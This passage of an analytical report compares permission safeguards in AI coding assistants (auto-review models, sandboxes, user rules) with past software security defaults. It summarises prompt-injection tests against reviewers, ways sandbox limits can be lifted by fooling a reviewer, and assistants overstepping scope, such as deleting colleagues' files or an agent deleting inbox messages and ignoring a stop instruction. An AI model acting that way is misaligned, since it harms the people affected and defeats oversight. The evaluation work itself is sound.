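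Codex's reviewer has more evidence. OpenAI gives it a condensed transcript that includes tool results and lets it run its own read-only checks, though the reviewer rarely runs them.

### What happened to 10,000 actions

In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed to leave the sandbox and went to the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user answered three questions instead of 720.

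The reviewer approved 99% of the requests it received, more than the 97% that Anthropic treats as a sign of careless clicking by people. But an approval rate alone doesn't show how careful a person or an automated reviewer is. To judge that, we would need to know how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes and how many of the seven denials were justified.

Nobody reviewed the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, so the sample doesn't show whether any of them did damage there.

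### What the providers' tests measured

Anthropic's figure of 89% comes from the experiment with paid testers described earlier. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, so adding prompts of this kind to auto mode would have provided almost no extra protection.

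Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

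Anthropic didn't assign people to modes at random. Someone working on a live database may choose manual approval because the work is dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages are also shares of the sessions that safety systems flagged, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode, perhaps because longer sessions give them more to flag. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would have contained serious harm, so auto mode would have the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how often each mode's sessions were flagged.

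To test prompt injection, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. In bypass mode, which has no reviewer, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The Claude models resisted nearly all of these attacks without a reviewer, so the test can't show how much protection auto mode adds.

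The Codex results are better evidence of what a reviewer can do. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review's protections prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The researchers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to either product's current defences.

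Attackers who can adapt succeed more often. Anthropic reports that on another benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could learn from each one. Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode also got through more often than Trajectory's. The reviewer missed 12% of all Apollo's attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards.

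OpenAI tested its reviewer, Auto-review, mostly on synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases in which the assistant overreached by sending data where it shouldn't, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues counted all injection categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

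### When the user doesn't state the limits

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a less obvious kind of mistake. It gave the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 routine jobs each, such as cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or branches. In one job, the user asks the assistant to delete stale files from a range of experiments. Under the answer key, the assistant may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't mention that limit. The assistant proposes deleting someone else's files, and the reviewer approves.

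| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These reviewers could barely tell out-of-scope actions from legitimate ones. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the legitimate ones. Claude Code's did a little better, blocking 46% and 37%, but chance could explain that gap. The three rows can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged only what its own assistant proposed. In the study, Codex's reviewer also checked sandboxed commands that changed something, which Codex runs without review by default.

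Stronger reviewing models didn't solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to complete any of the second-step reviews, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the limits in the request worked much better. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request saying which environment, owner and component the assistant could touch, then had the reviewers judge the same actions again. Misses fell from 67% to 8% for Claude Code, from 92% to between 20% and 26% for Codex, and from 80% to 20% for Qwen Code. False blocks fell to 2% or 3%. The starting figures differ from the table because Yang and colleagues reran the reviewers on the original requests for this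 comparison. Across the study, Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

The assistants improved even more than the reviewers. When the assistants redid all the jobs with the limits stated, they took no out-of-scope actions in any of the 384 runs.

Some misses remained because a reviewer can have the rule but lack the information to tell whether an action breaks it. For example, a command to cancel job 4812 doesn't show whose job that is. Yang and colleagues built a common version of the review procedure and ran it with nine models. Even with the limits stated, it missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. This counts against Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results from the reviewer, but showing them would expose the reviewer to injected instructions,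 a risk the study didn't test.

Codex's remaining misses had another cause. In one run with the limits stated, its reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them. It had rated the risk of those 16 as only medium, and nearly all of its explanations mentioned that the action was small, contained or reversible. That reasoning may be sensible for a stray temporary file, but it doesn't protect a colleague whose work the assistant deletes.

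### How a reviewer can catch 89% and miss 54%

The two sets of tests mostly measure different abilities. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, so a reviewer could recognise many of them from the command alone. Most of the actions Yang and colleagues tested would have been fine on a different target. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that excluded them appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results, so the reviewer could only guess or block everything doubtful.

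A reviewer's overall miss rate therefore depends on the mix. Suppose it misses 11% of the clearly dangerous actions and 54% of those that break an unstated limit. If one out-of-scope action in five is of the unstated kind, the overall miss rate is

0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 54% ≈ 20%

If four in five are, it's about 45%. Yang and colleagues' benchmark deliberately leaves the limits vague, so its miss rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Anthropic's 52 real cases may understate the everyday miss rate, because they include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. If an assistant deletes a colleague's old files and nobody notices, the case may never be included.

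These misses shouldn't all be counted as failures of review, because a stranger reading the same request would have made many of the same mistakes. But the user often knows the rule the reviewer was missing. This gives a permission prompt an advantage over a reviewing model, at least when the prompt shows whose files are at stake and the user reads it.

Users can pass on some of that knowledge in advance. If someone tells Claude not to delete anything outside the cache folder, the reviewer treats that as a reason to block such deletions. But Claude Code doesn't store the instruction as a rule, and may lose it when it shortens a long conversation. A permanent rule avoids that problem, but the user has to think of it first. That strengthens the case for the clarifying questions that auto mode discourages.

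### Commands that don't show their effects

A reviewing model, like a person reading a prompt, can't always predict what a command will do. For example, `make clean` might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode on two sets of such problems. On 682 tasks in which carrying out a reasonable-looking request could cause harm, the assistant did harm in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. On 102 tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the assistant to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. The comparison is rough because they used auto mode's rules with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, and the runs without approval used different software around the assistant. A Claude model might have done better as the reviewer, but no model can recognise harm that isn't in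 the material it receives.

Their own system, Caper, runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace with the network off, then gives the reviewer a short report on which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves and otherwise restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer in Claude Code, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the larger set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks. The standalone version blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool, and its reviews took about three seconds, no longer than without the report.

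In the clean-up, a report like this would list the photographs among the deleted files before the loss became permanent. Caper can't undo an email or a change on a remote server, so it has to keep commands off the network while it tests them. The researchers also didn't test Caper against attackers who know about it and delay the harm until after the trial run.

### What a sandbox guarantees

A sandbox doesn't have to judge whether an action is wise, so a misunderstanding or a persuasive line in a README can't create an exception to its limits. It needs to limit both file and network access. Anthropic explains that without network limits, a hijacked assistant could send out private keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a guide to Claude Code's built-in sandbox, describes a default in May that let commands read nearly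 everything on the computer but write only to the project folder. Only the network limits kept commands from sending private files elsewhere.

Besides leaving the project folder exposed, a sandbox has other gaps:

- It can't tell good uses of an approved address from bad ones. Approving all of github.com, for example, gives an assistant a place to upload private files, much like the upload through Anthropic's own address in the Cowork attack.
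- Claude Code's version covers shell commands but not Claude's own file tools, or its control of the screen.
- It can't separate a user's jobs from a colleague's on a shared computing cluster if the user's account can cancel both. Most of the mistakes that Yang and colleagues studied would get past it if the work required that access.

Sandboxes also make some work harder. Docker, a common tool for packaging and running software, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users have to let it run outside. Linux users may need to install extra packages. But Anthropic's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, and unlike a reviewing model, it doesn't approve the remaining requests itself.

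How firm a sandbox's limits are depends on who can lift them. In May, if Claude Code's sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran commands without it. Claude can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox unless the user turns that option off. When people combine the sandbox with auto mode, Claude lists the web addresses a command needs, and the reviewing model decides whether to allow access to them for that command. Auto-review has a similar role in Codex. The sandbox still leaves the reviewing model fewer decisions to get wrong, but an attacker who can fool that model may be able to get the limits lifted.

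### Willison's case for a sandbox by default

Willison would rather rely on a sandbox than on a reviewing model, and he worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage. But one of his examples in March was a different kind of attack, through software that a project depends on. Auto mode's default rules let Claude install the packages a project lists, so if an attacker has tampered with one, the reviewer may approve its installation as routine. Willison pointed to LiteLLM, a package involved in such an attack that same morning.

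When Anthropic published its injection results in August, Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in most of a small number of trials, as Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Willison agreed with Rehberger that anyone who might attract an attacker should run assistants in a sandbox, restrict their network access, and keep passwords and personal folders out of reach.

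The case is strong for injection. Rehberger's result shows that zero successes in 720 attempts was no guarantee against an attack outside the test, though it doesn't give a success rate for ordinary attacks. OpenAI is also cautious about its own reviewer, Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers could mislead it into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees.

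A sandbox is weaker against accidents, because it can't prevent damage inside the project folder, while a reviewer might. Willison's argument is therefore a better case for adding a sandbox to auto mode than for choosing between the two.

### Why the firmer safeguard is sometimes optional

Codex and Claude Code do much the same work, so the technology alone can't explain why only Codex has its sandbox on by default. Anthropic explains its choice mainly by the maintenance a sandbox requires, since every new tool may need its own exception. OpenAI accepted that inconvenience. In an account of its own use of Codex, it says it lets the assistant work freely inside firm limits and stops riskier actions for review.

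Anthropic also argues that the strength of a sandbox should depend on how well users can supervise the assistant. That is why it gave Cowork's users a virtual machine, while Claude Code began by asking users to approve commands. This made sense while programmers were doing the approving, but auto mode now makes most of those decisions. By Anthropic's principle, the case for giving Claude Code users a sandbox is stronger now than it was at launch.

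Claude Code's built-in sandbox needs WSL2 on Windows, which is an obstacle to turning it on by default. On Macs it needs no extra software, so Anthropic could turn it on by default there now and let users add exceptions when something breaks.

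## How security defaults changed in earlier software

Claude Code comes with a sandbox that is off until the user sets it up, mainly because it interferes with other tools. Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 with its firewall off for much the same reason. Microsoft turned the firewall on by default almost three years later, after a worm had spread around the world. The change is some evidence that companies correct their own defaults, but it took a long time and customers were harmed in the meantime.

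Six earlier changes to security defaults, four of them at Microsoft, give some idea of what makes a company change a risky default and how long it takes. No legislature ordered any of the six, but it took a law to end universal default passwords on smart devices in the UK.

### The firewall in Windows XP

The firewall in the original Windows XP blocked incoming network traffic that the computer hadn't requested. It was off by default, and a set-up wizard or the user had to turn it on separately for each connection. According to Petri's *Evolution of Windows Firewall*, this was because older programs might stop working and many users wouldn't have known how to set up their programs to work through it.

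The Blaster worm started spreading on 11 August 2003. It used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in mid-July, and users who hadn't installed the fix could be infected without making any other mistake. Nineteen research universities spent an average of about $300,000 each on cleanup over five weeks. Microsoft pointed out at the time that Windows XP's built-in firewall would have stopped the worm. In *Don't Toss That Personal Firewall*, Seltzer (2004) objected that people had very little reason to run it. He argued that a less troublesome firewall, on by default, would have prevented much of the damage.

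Within three days of the Blaster worm outbreak, Microsoft said it would ship new copies of Windows XP with the firewall on. *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (Bekker, 2003) quotes Microsoft's director of security strategy, Steven Lipner, who said the old default was "probably the right decision when we shipped XP". Russ Cooper, a security expert and frequent critic of Microsoft, welcomed the change and said the company had never before altered the defaults of an existing product.

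People who already had XP got the new default a year later, in August 2004, when Microsoft released the Service Pack 2 update. According to the US government notice *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (CISA, 2004), the update turned the firewall on "in almost all configurations".

The change caused the most trouble for companies' IT departments. Web browsing and email still worked, because the user's computer starts those exchanges, but the firewall could block file sharing, instant messaging and the tools administrators used to manage computers remotely. Microsoft warned companies to test the update before installing it widely.

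The new Windows firewall also made exceptions much easier to manage. Users of the old firewall had to know which numbered ports a program used. The new one let them allow a program by name, often straight from a pop-up, and let administrators set the rules for a whole company. Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* acknowledged that people often ignored security features for fear that "something might break". Without these improvements, many people would probably have responded to the new default by turning the firewall off.

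Microsoft also lost some business because of Blaster. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reports First Quarter Earnings* (2003) describes a $768 million fall in unearned revenue, money from long-term contracts that a company hasn't yet counted as sales. Microsoft had expected a fall of $200 million to $300 million. Its chief financial officer, John Connors, said sales staff had been busy helping customers deal with Blaster. According to CRN's *Microsoft CFO Says Security Concerns, Channel Reorg Hurt Quarter* (2003), he said security concerns had drawn customers and sales staff "away from closing new deals". But he also blamed weak corporate spending, an optimistic forecast and a reorganisation, so Blaster's share of the shortfall is unknown. Microsoft announced the new default ten weeks before it published these results, so the reported shortfall didn't cause the decision, though fear of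 losing business may have influenced it.

Computers with Service Pack 2 had far fewer infections. In July 2005, Microsoft (2005) said they were 13 to 15 times less likely than computers with earlier versions of XP to catch some of the most common malware. A year later, Microsoft published data from its malware removal tool, which ran on 270 million computers in March 2006. CRN's *Backdoors, Bots Biggest Threats To Windows* (2006) reports that computers with Service Pack 2 made up 89% of those the tool had cleaned, mainly because the tool ran on so many of them. After Microsoft adjusted for that, their share was 3%, compared with 63% for the two earlier versions of XP combined.

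The improvement wasn't due to the firewall alone. Service Pack 2 also tightened Internet Explorer's security, which Seltzer considered more important. Matt Braverman, who wrote Microsoft's report on the data, said people with the update were also more likely to get automatic fixes and perhaps less likely to take risks online. Many people went a long time without these benefits because they hadn't installed the update. Microsoft had distributed more than 250 million copies when one of its executives called the low rate of upgrades a disappointment, according to eWeek's *Microsoft: XP SP2 Adoption Lags Overseas*.

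### User Account Control

Microsoft started with a strict default in Windows Vista, which went on sale to the public in January 2007, and then loosened it. Before Vista, the only account on most home computers had full administrative rights, so any program could change the whole system. Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which asked the user for approval before a program made such a change.

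Fathi reported in *User Account Control*, a post from October 2008, that Microsoft had found at least one prompt in half of all sessions during Vista's first months. By the first service pack, that share had fallen to a third. A session lasted from logging on to logging off, or 24 hours at most. A programmer using Claude Code's old default could easily see more prompts in ten minutes than a typical Vista user saw in a day.

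Even so, people hated UAC. One user complained that it asked them to confirm what they had just told the computer to do. A Microsoft dealer wrote on the company's blog that a customer wanted to switch to Apple because of it. Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* called it one of Vista's most hated features.

Users with administrative rights approved 89% of prompts in Vista, and 91% after the first service pack. As with Claude Code's 97%, the rate alone doesn't show that they were careless. A Microsoft lab study provided better evidence. Only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one. With redesigned prompts, the share who could give those details rose to 83%. Fathi doesn't say how many people took part in either test.

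UAC had a clearer effect on software developers. By August 2008, the number of different programs and tasks that triggered prompts had fallen 78%, from 775,312 to 168,149. Fathi attributes this to developers rewriting programs that had required administrative rights unnecessarily. A program without those rights can do less damage if an attacker takes it over, so the rewrites protected even people who never read a prompt.

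Windows 7, released in October 2009, prompted users less often by default. According to Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, it prompted when a program tried to change the system, but not when users changed Windows settings themselves. To choose between the old and new defaults, Microsoft gave each to half of a group of testers. DeVaan, in *Update on UAC*, reports that people found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. That happened in about one in seven sessions under the old default and one in 24 under the new one. Microsoft found no meaningful difference in how often malware got onto the two groups' computers.

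This test provided better evidence than most of what exists on AI assistants, because it compared two defaults among people using their own computers for ordinary work. But DeVaan doesn't give the number of testers, and infections may have been too rare to reveal a difference. The test also ran before Windows 7 went on sale, when attackers had little reason to target its quieter setting.

People who tested the early version soon found that a malicious program could imitate the user's keystrokes and turn UAC off without triggering a prompt. DeVaan replied that this wasn't a vulnerability, because the program would already have to be running on the computer. Dozens of commenters disagreed, and many asked for just one extra prompt, shown when something tried to change the UAC setting itself. Microsoft gave way on 5 February 2009, about a day after DeVaan's post, and announced in *UAC Feedback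 and Follow-Up* that it would add the prompt. This was an easy concession because people rarely change that setting.

The quieter default had a longer-lasting weakness in that it lets some Windows components gain administrative rights silently, and attackers have learned to exploit them. Google Project Zero's *Windows Administrator Protection* cites a public collection of 81 ways around UAC. Microsoft has fixed some of them, but malware regularly uses known ones, and few people switch to the stricter setting. Vista's default may not have protected people better, though, since they approved nine in ten of its prompts.

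Microsoft now offers an optional feature that is closer to Vista's original rule. *Administrator protection* describes how it requires the user to authorise every administrative action. In *Strengthening Windows trust and security through user transparency and consent* (February 2026), Microsoft announced further work on making Windows secure by default. It promised developers tools to adapt and said it remained committed to keeping existing apps working, the same concern that had kept XP's firewall off.

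### Office macros

A macro is a small program inside an Office document. Macros save people a lot of repetitive work, but one in a file from a stranger can install malware. For years, Office showed a warning with a button that let the macro run, so an attacker only had to persuade someone to click it.

By 2022 the harm from macros was clear. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) cites the security firm Expel, which found that 82% of the pre-ransomware incidents it saw in the first quarter began with Word documents containing macros or with zipped JavaScript files. Another firm, Netskope, reported that malicious Office files made up 31% of the malware downloads it blocked.

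In February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the button that enabled macros in Office files from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* shows the replacement, a warning whose only button leads to an explanation of the risk. Users who need a macro can still unblock it, but doing so takes more than one click. Companies can also keep using macros in internal documents.

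Microsoft withdrew the block in early July after complaints, as the security company Sophos reported in *That didn't last*. On 20 July Microsoft announced that the block was coming back, with clearer instructions for common situations, such as files on a company's shared drive. Some people still disliked it. One reader told Sophos that the block punished people for helping their co-workers, because he now had to send colleagues a macro as text, with a page of instructions.

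Sophos wrote that blocking macros by default was a small step that had taken 20 years. Microsoft withdrew the block within five months of announcing it. People whose macros stop working know immediately that the new default is responsible, but nobody can identify the attacks it has prevented. The figures from Expel and Netskope cover the period before the block, so they don't show how much it helped.

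### Android, Zoom and Recall

Android used to list an app's permissions before installation, and people had to accept all of them or do without the app. Android 6.0, released in 2015, made apps ask for permissions while running, so a request for the camera could appear when someone tried to take a picture. Google (2015) told developers that people would no longer have to accept a list before installing an app. The safer design therefore also removed an obstacle to trying new apps, which suited Google and app developers.

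Android still took seven years to make this change. Hiroshi Lockheimer, who ran Android engineering, told the Guardian that developers had built apps since 2008 on the assumption that nobody could turn off functions "behind their backs". Google had briefly released a tool called App ops that let people do that, then withdrew it. According to Android Authority, Lockheimer said Google first needed to change how apps asked for permission. *Marshmallow and User Data* (Smith and Hogben, 2016) explains that the new permission system was mandatory only for apps written for Android 6.0 or later. Older apps kept the old permission list so that they wouldn't break, but their users had to wait for developers to update them.

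Zoom changed its defaults much faster. When the pandemic began in early 2020, schools and families started using its video calls, and strangers began joining meetings to shout abuse or show pornography. In early April, within weeks of the first wave of intrusions, Zoom turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for free accounts and some paid ones. At about the same time, New York City told its schools to stop using Zoom. The new defaults barely inconvenienced most hosts, since an invitation link could include the password and letting guests in took only a click.

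Microsoft changed the default for Recall before most customers could use it. Recall takes frequent snapshots of a PC's screen so the user can search for things they saw earlier. Microsoft planned to make a preview widely available on new Copilot+ PCs on 18 June 2024. After scrutiny from a UK regulator and criticism from security researchers, it announced on 7 June that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft makes Windows' Recall feature opt-in following cybersecurity concerns*, 2024). Days later, it postponed the wide release and said volunteer testers would get the feature first (Microsoft, *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, 2024).

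### What made companies act

| Case | What prompted the change | Time on the riskier default | Cost to the company | What the safer default took away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XP firewall | A worm outbreak | Almost three years | Disrupted sales | Some file sharing and remote management |
| UAC | Security concerns, then complaints about prompts | Years before Vista; the strict version lasted under three | Annoyed customers | Time and attention |
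| Office macros | Years of attacks | About 20 years | Complaints about the block | One-click use of macros from the internet |
| Android permissions | No single incident | Seven years | Updating apps, mostly for developers | Apps' guaranteed access |
| Zoom | Intruders in meetings | Weeks after the intrusions began | A ban in New York's schools | Instant entry for guests |
| Recall | Criticism before release | None | A delayed launch | The feature itself, until the user turns it on |

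The firewall, the macro block and Zoom's passwords all became defaults after visible harm. Microsoft's Recall is a more encouraging case, because critics got the default changed before ordinary customers had the product. They could describe the danger in advance, and their criticism threatened the launch.

How long each change took seems to depend more on how much people already relied on the old default than on how severe the harm was. Microsoft kept the button for enabling macros for about 20 years, even though macros helped start ransomware attacks that can shut down a whole company, while Zoom changed its defaults within weeks to stop pranksters. Companies had built years of office work around macros, and developers had built Android apps that expected to get every permission they requested. Zoom's new users had few habits to break, and nobody relied on Recall yet.

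Whether a safer default lasts also seems to depend on what it takes away from users. XP's firewall mostly blocked connections that home users didn't want, and Microsoft kept it on. Microsoft loosened UAC, which interrupted people doing things they had chosen to do. Blocking macros falls between these cases, which may be why Microsoft changed its mind twice.

It's harder to tell how much the companies' own losses mattered. Microsoft lost some business after Blaster, and Zoom risked losing schools as customers. But UAC's unpopularity pushed Microsoft towards fewer prompts, so customer pressure can lead a company to remove safeguards as well as add them.

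These six cases also make companies look better than they probably are, because in each one a company eventually changed a default to improve security. This list would look the same if companies had fixed six risky defaults and left sixty alone. The cases show that companies sometimes make such changes without a law requiring them, but not how often.

### How far this applies to AI assistants

Claude Code includes a sandbox but leaves it off by default, much as Windows XP did with its firewall in 2002. Microsoft turned the firewall on by default only in response to a worm, but it also made exceptions simpler, which Anthropic could do without waiting for a disaster. Codex's default of no network access is even closer to XP's firewall, except that it blocks outgoing connections instead of incoming ones. OpenAI has kept that default despite the extra prompts it causes.

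Macros are the nearest precedent for prompt injection. A macro in a downloaded document and an instruction in a downloaded README both let a stranger use the user's privileges. Microsoft could solve much of the problem because Office can distinguish macros from ordinary text and check whether a file came from the internet. A language model can't reliably distinguish instructions from ordinary text, so a provider has to limit what the assistant can do after reading the README.

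The comparison is weaker for accidents. A firewall or a macro block can stop an outsider without making the computer much less useful, but an assistant can delete the wrong photographs without an outsider's involvement, because the ability to change files is also what makes it useful. Turning that ability off would be like Microsoft's solution for Recall, but few people would want an assistant without it. Some protections reduce the risk without removing the feature. Replit's separation of test databases from live ones did this, and an undo function for deleted files would too. If the earlier cases are a guide, providers will find protections like these easier to keep on than frequent prompts.

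Accidents with AI assistants are also less likely to create the kind of public pressure that followed the Blaster worm, which hit thousands of organisations in the same week for the same reason. An assistant's mistakes happen one at a time. *Microsoft on securing the agentic insider*, a post on the company's official blog, links recent concern about AI safety to the growing number of publicly disclosed incidents, but one person's lost photographs are unlikely to be disclosed that way.

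AI providers have no equivalent of Microsoft's malware removal tool, which could recognise known malware on millions of computers, whoever owned them. This let Microsoft compare infection rates between versions of Windows. A provider can't recognise a mistaken deletion without knowing what the user wanted. Anthropic tried to infer this by having a model grade flagged sessions, which is much less certain than scanning for a known virus.

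AI products also change faster. Microsoft released Service Pack 2 a year after the promise it made following Blaster, and many people then didn't install it. Anthropic took about five months to turn auto mode from an optional preview into the default for individuals, and a new version of an assistant can reach most of its users within days. A provider could therefore correct a bad default much sooner than Microsoft did, but it could also loosen a good one just as quickly, perhaps before anyone has measured its effect. Microsoft published its first infection figures for Service Pack 2 eleven months after releasing it, and an eleven-month-old test of an AI assistant may describe a model that few people still use.

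UAC's history is a warning about auto mode in particular. Microsoft and Anthropic each had evidence that people approved nearly everything, ran a test in which the quieter default did at least as well, and then let software approve some actions silently. Attackers spent the years after Microsoft's change looking for ways to get Windows to approve their own actions. Anthropic's reviewer examines each action, which the Windows 7 default didn't do for its trusted components, and Anthropic can update the reviewer far more often. But the reviewer's favourable test results date from before most attackers had a reason to study it.

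If Microsoft and Google were slow to change their defaults because people depended on the old ones, AI assistant providers should find it easier to tighten their settings now than in a few years. Some engineers already leave agents running overnight, and a sandbox that is on by default would interrupt some of that work. It would interrupt more once companies have built their routines around assistants with unrestricted access.

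## Leaving permissions to users and employers

Providers can leave some decisions about permissions to users, who can write their own rules for an assistant, and to employers, who can set rules for everyone who works for them. Both know things that a provider can't. But the rules users write are mostly very loose, and employers' rules protect only people whose employer has set some.

### What a provider can't know

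In the clean-up example, only the user knows that last year's photographs are worth keeping. Unstated limits like this one cause most of the reviewing models' misses, and improving the models won't supply the missing information.

People also disagree about which risks are worth taking. Michael and Roesner describe a hypothetical provider that stops its assistant from sending passport details to any website except a recognised airline's. This rule is too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the US what personal data an imaginary assistant could share with other services, and found similar disagreement. Participants withheld passport information 54% of the time, though some tasks needed it.

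Employers know which commitments their staff may make. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, describes an assistant that processes invoices, notices that a subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The company may already have approved the supplier and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, which was not part of the assistant's job.

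An employer also has better incentives than a provider, which bore only 2% of the losses in the earlier worked example. An employer pays for the time its staff spend on permission prompts and for most of the damage when an assistant deletes a colleague's files, so it has good reason to weigh one against the other. It has less reason to worry about harm to outsiders, such as customers whose data leaks.

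### The rules users write

By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic's figures imply that about 97% of the people with such a rule had allowed either every command or anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad.

Some of these users may have thought they were only approving their own scripts. But expertise doesn't seem to prevent the habit, since Trębacz and colleagues found it among "a sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI. OpenAI advises people to allow precise commands instead, such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests. Even that rule usually lets the assistant run code it wrote itself, because it can edit the tests.

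A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. These sessions may still have had limits, because Anthropic says rules that forbid a command work in that mode, but the company doesn't say how many of these users had written any.

All these figures come from a period when Claude Code constantly prompted users by default, so they mostly show what people do to avoid prompts. People might write more careful rules if the default prompted them less often.

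Users also state limits in plain language, often in a file of standing instructions called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 870 security rules that a model picked out from 481 of these files in public projects. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules matched a control built into Claude Code, depending on how close the match had to be. A user can enforce "Never run npm publish" by setting Claude Code to block that command every time, but writing the rule in CLAUDE.md doesn't turn on that block. No built-in control matches the similar-looking rule "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls can check commands and file paths but not the contents of a commit.

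The percentages are rough because Yan's files came from GitHub search results, and a manual check showed that the search for rules found only about two-thirds of the rules. Instructions can work well even when nothing enforces them. In Yang and colleagues' study, the assistants stopped overreaching once the requests stated the limits. But Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

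### Yan's experiment

In August 2026, Yan tested whether people get better protection by setting rules before an assistant starts work. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went further, and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

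One group of participants approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model let some actions run and asked the participant about the rest. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
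|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Users' own rules gave the weakest protection, though only the difference from the first group remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time. In all three groups, the assistant completed nearly all the necessary actions.

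The rules did so little because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left them to decide each time a prompt appeared. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, the rules blocked 31, allowed 15 and sent the other 199 to a prompt, where people approved 133. So people had explicitly approved 90% of the overreaching actions that ran.

"Ask" was a sensible choice for spending money, because the task called for an airport ride but not the lounge pass. "Never" would have blocked the ride, and "allow" would have let the assistant buy the pass. For private information, "never" would have blocked nothing the task required, because every action of that kind was overreach. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information, although they could not have known what the day would involve.

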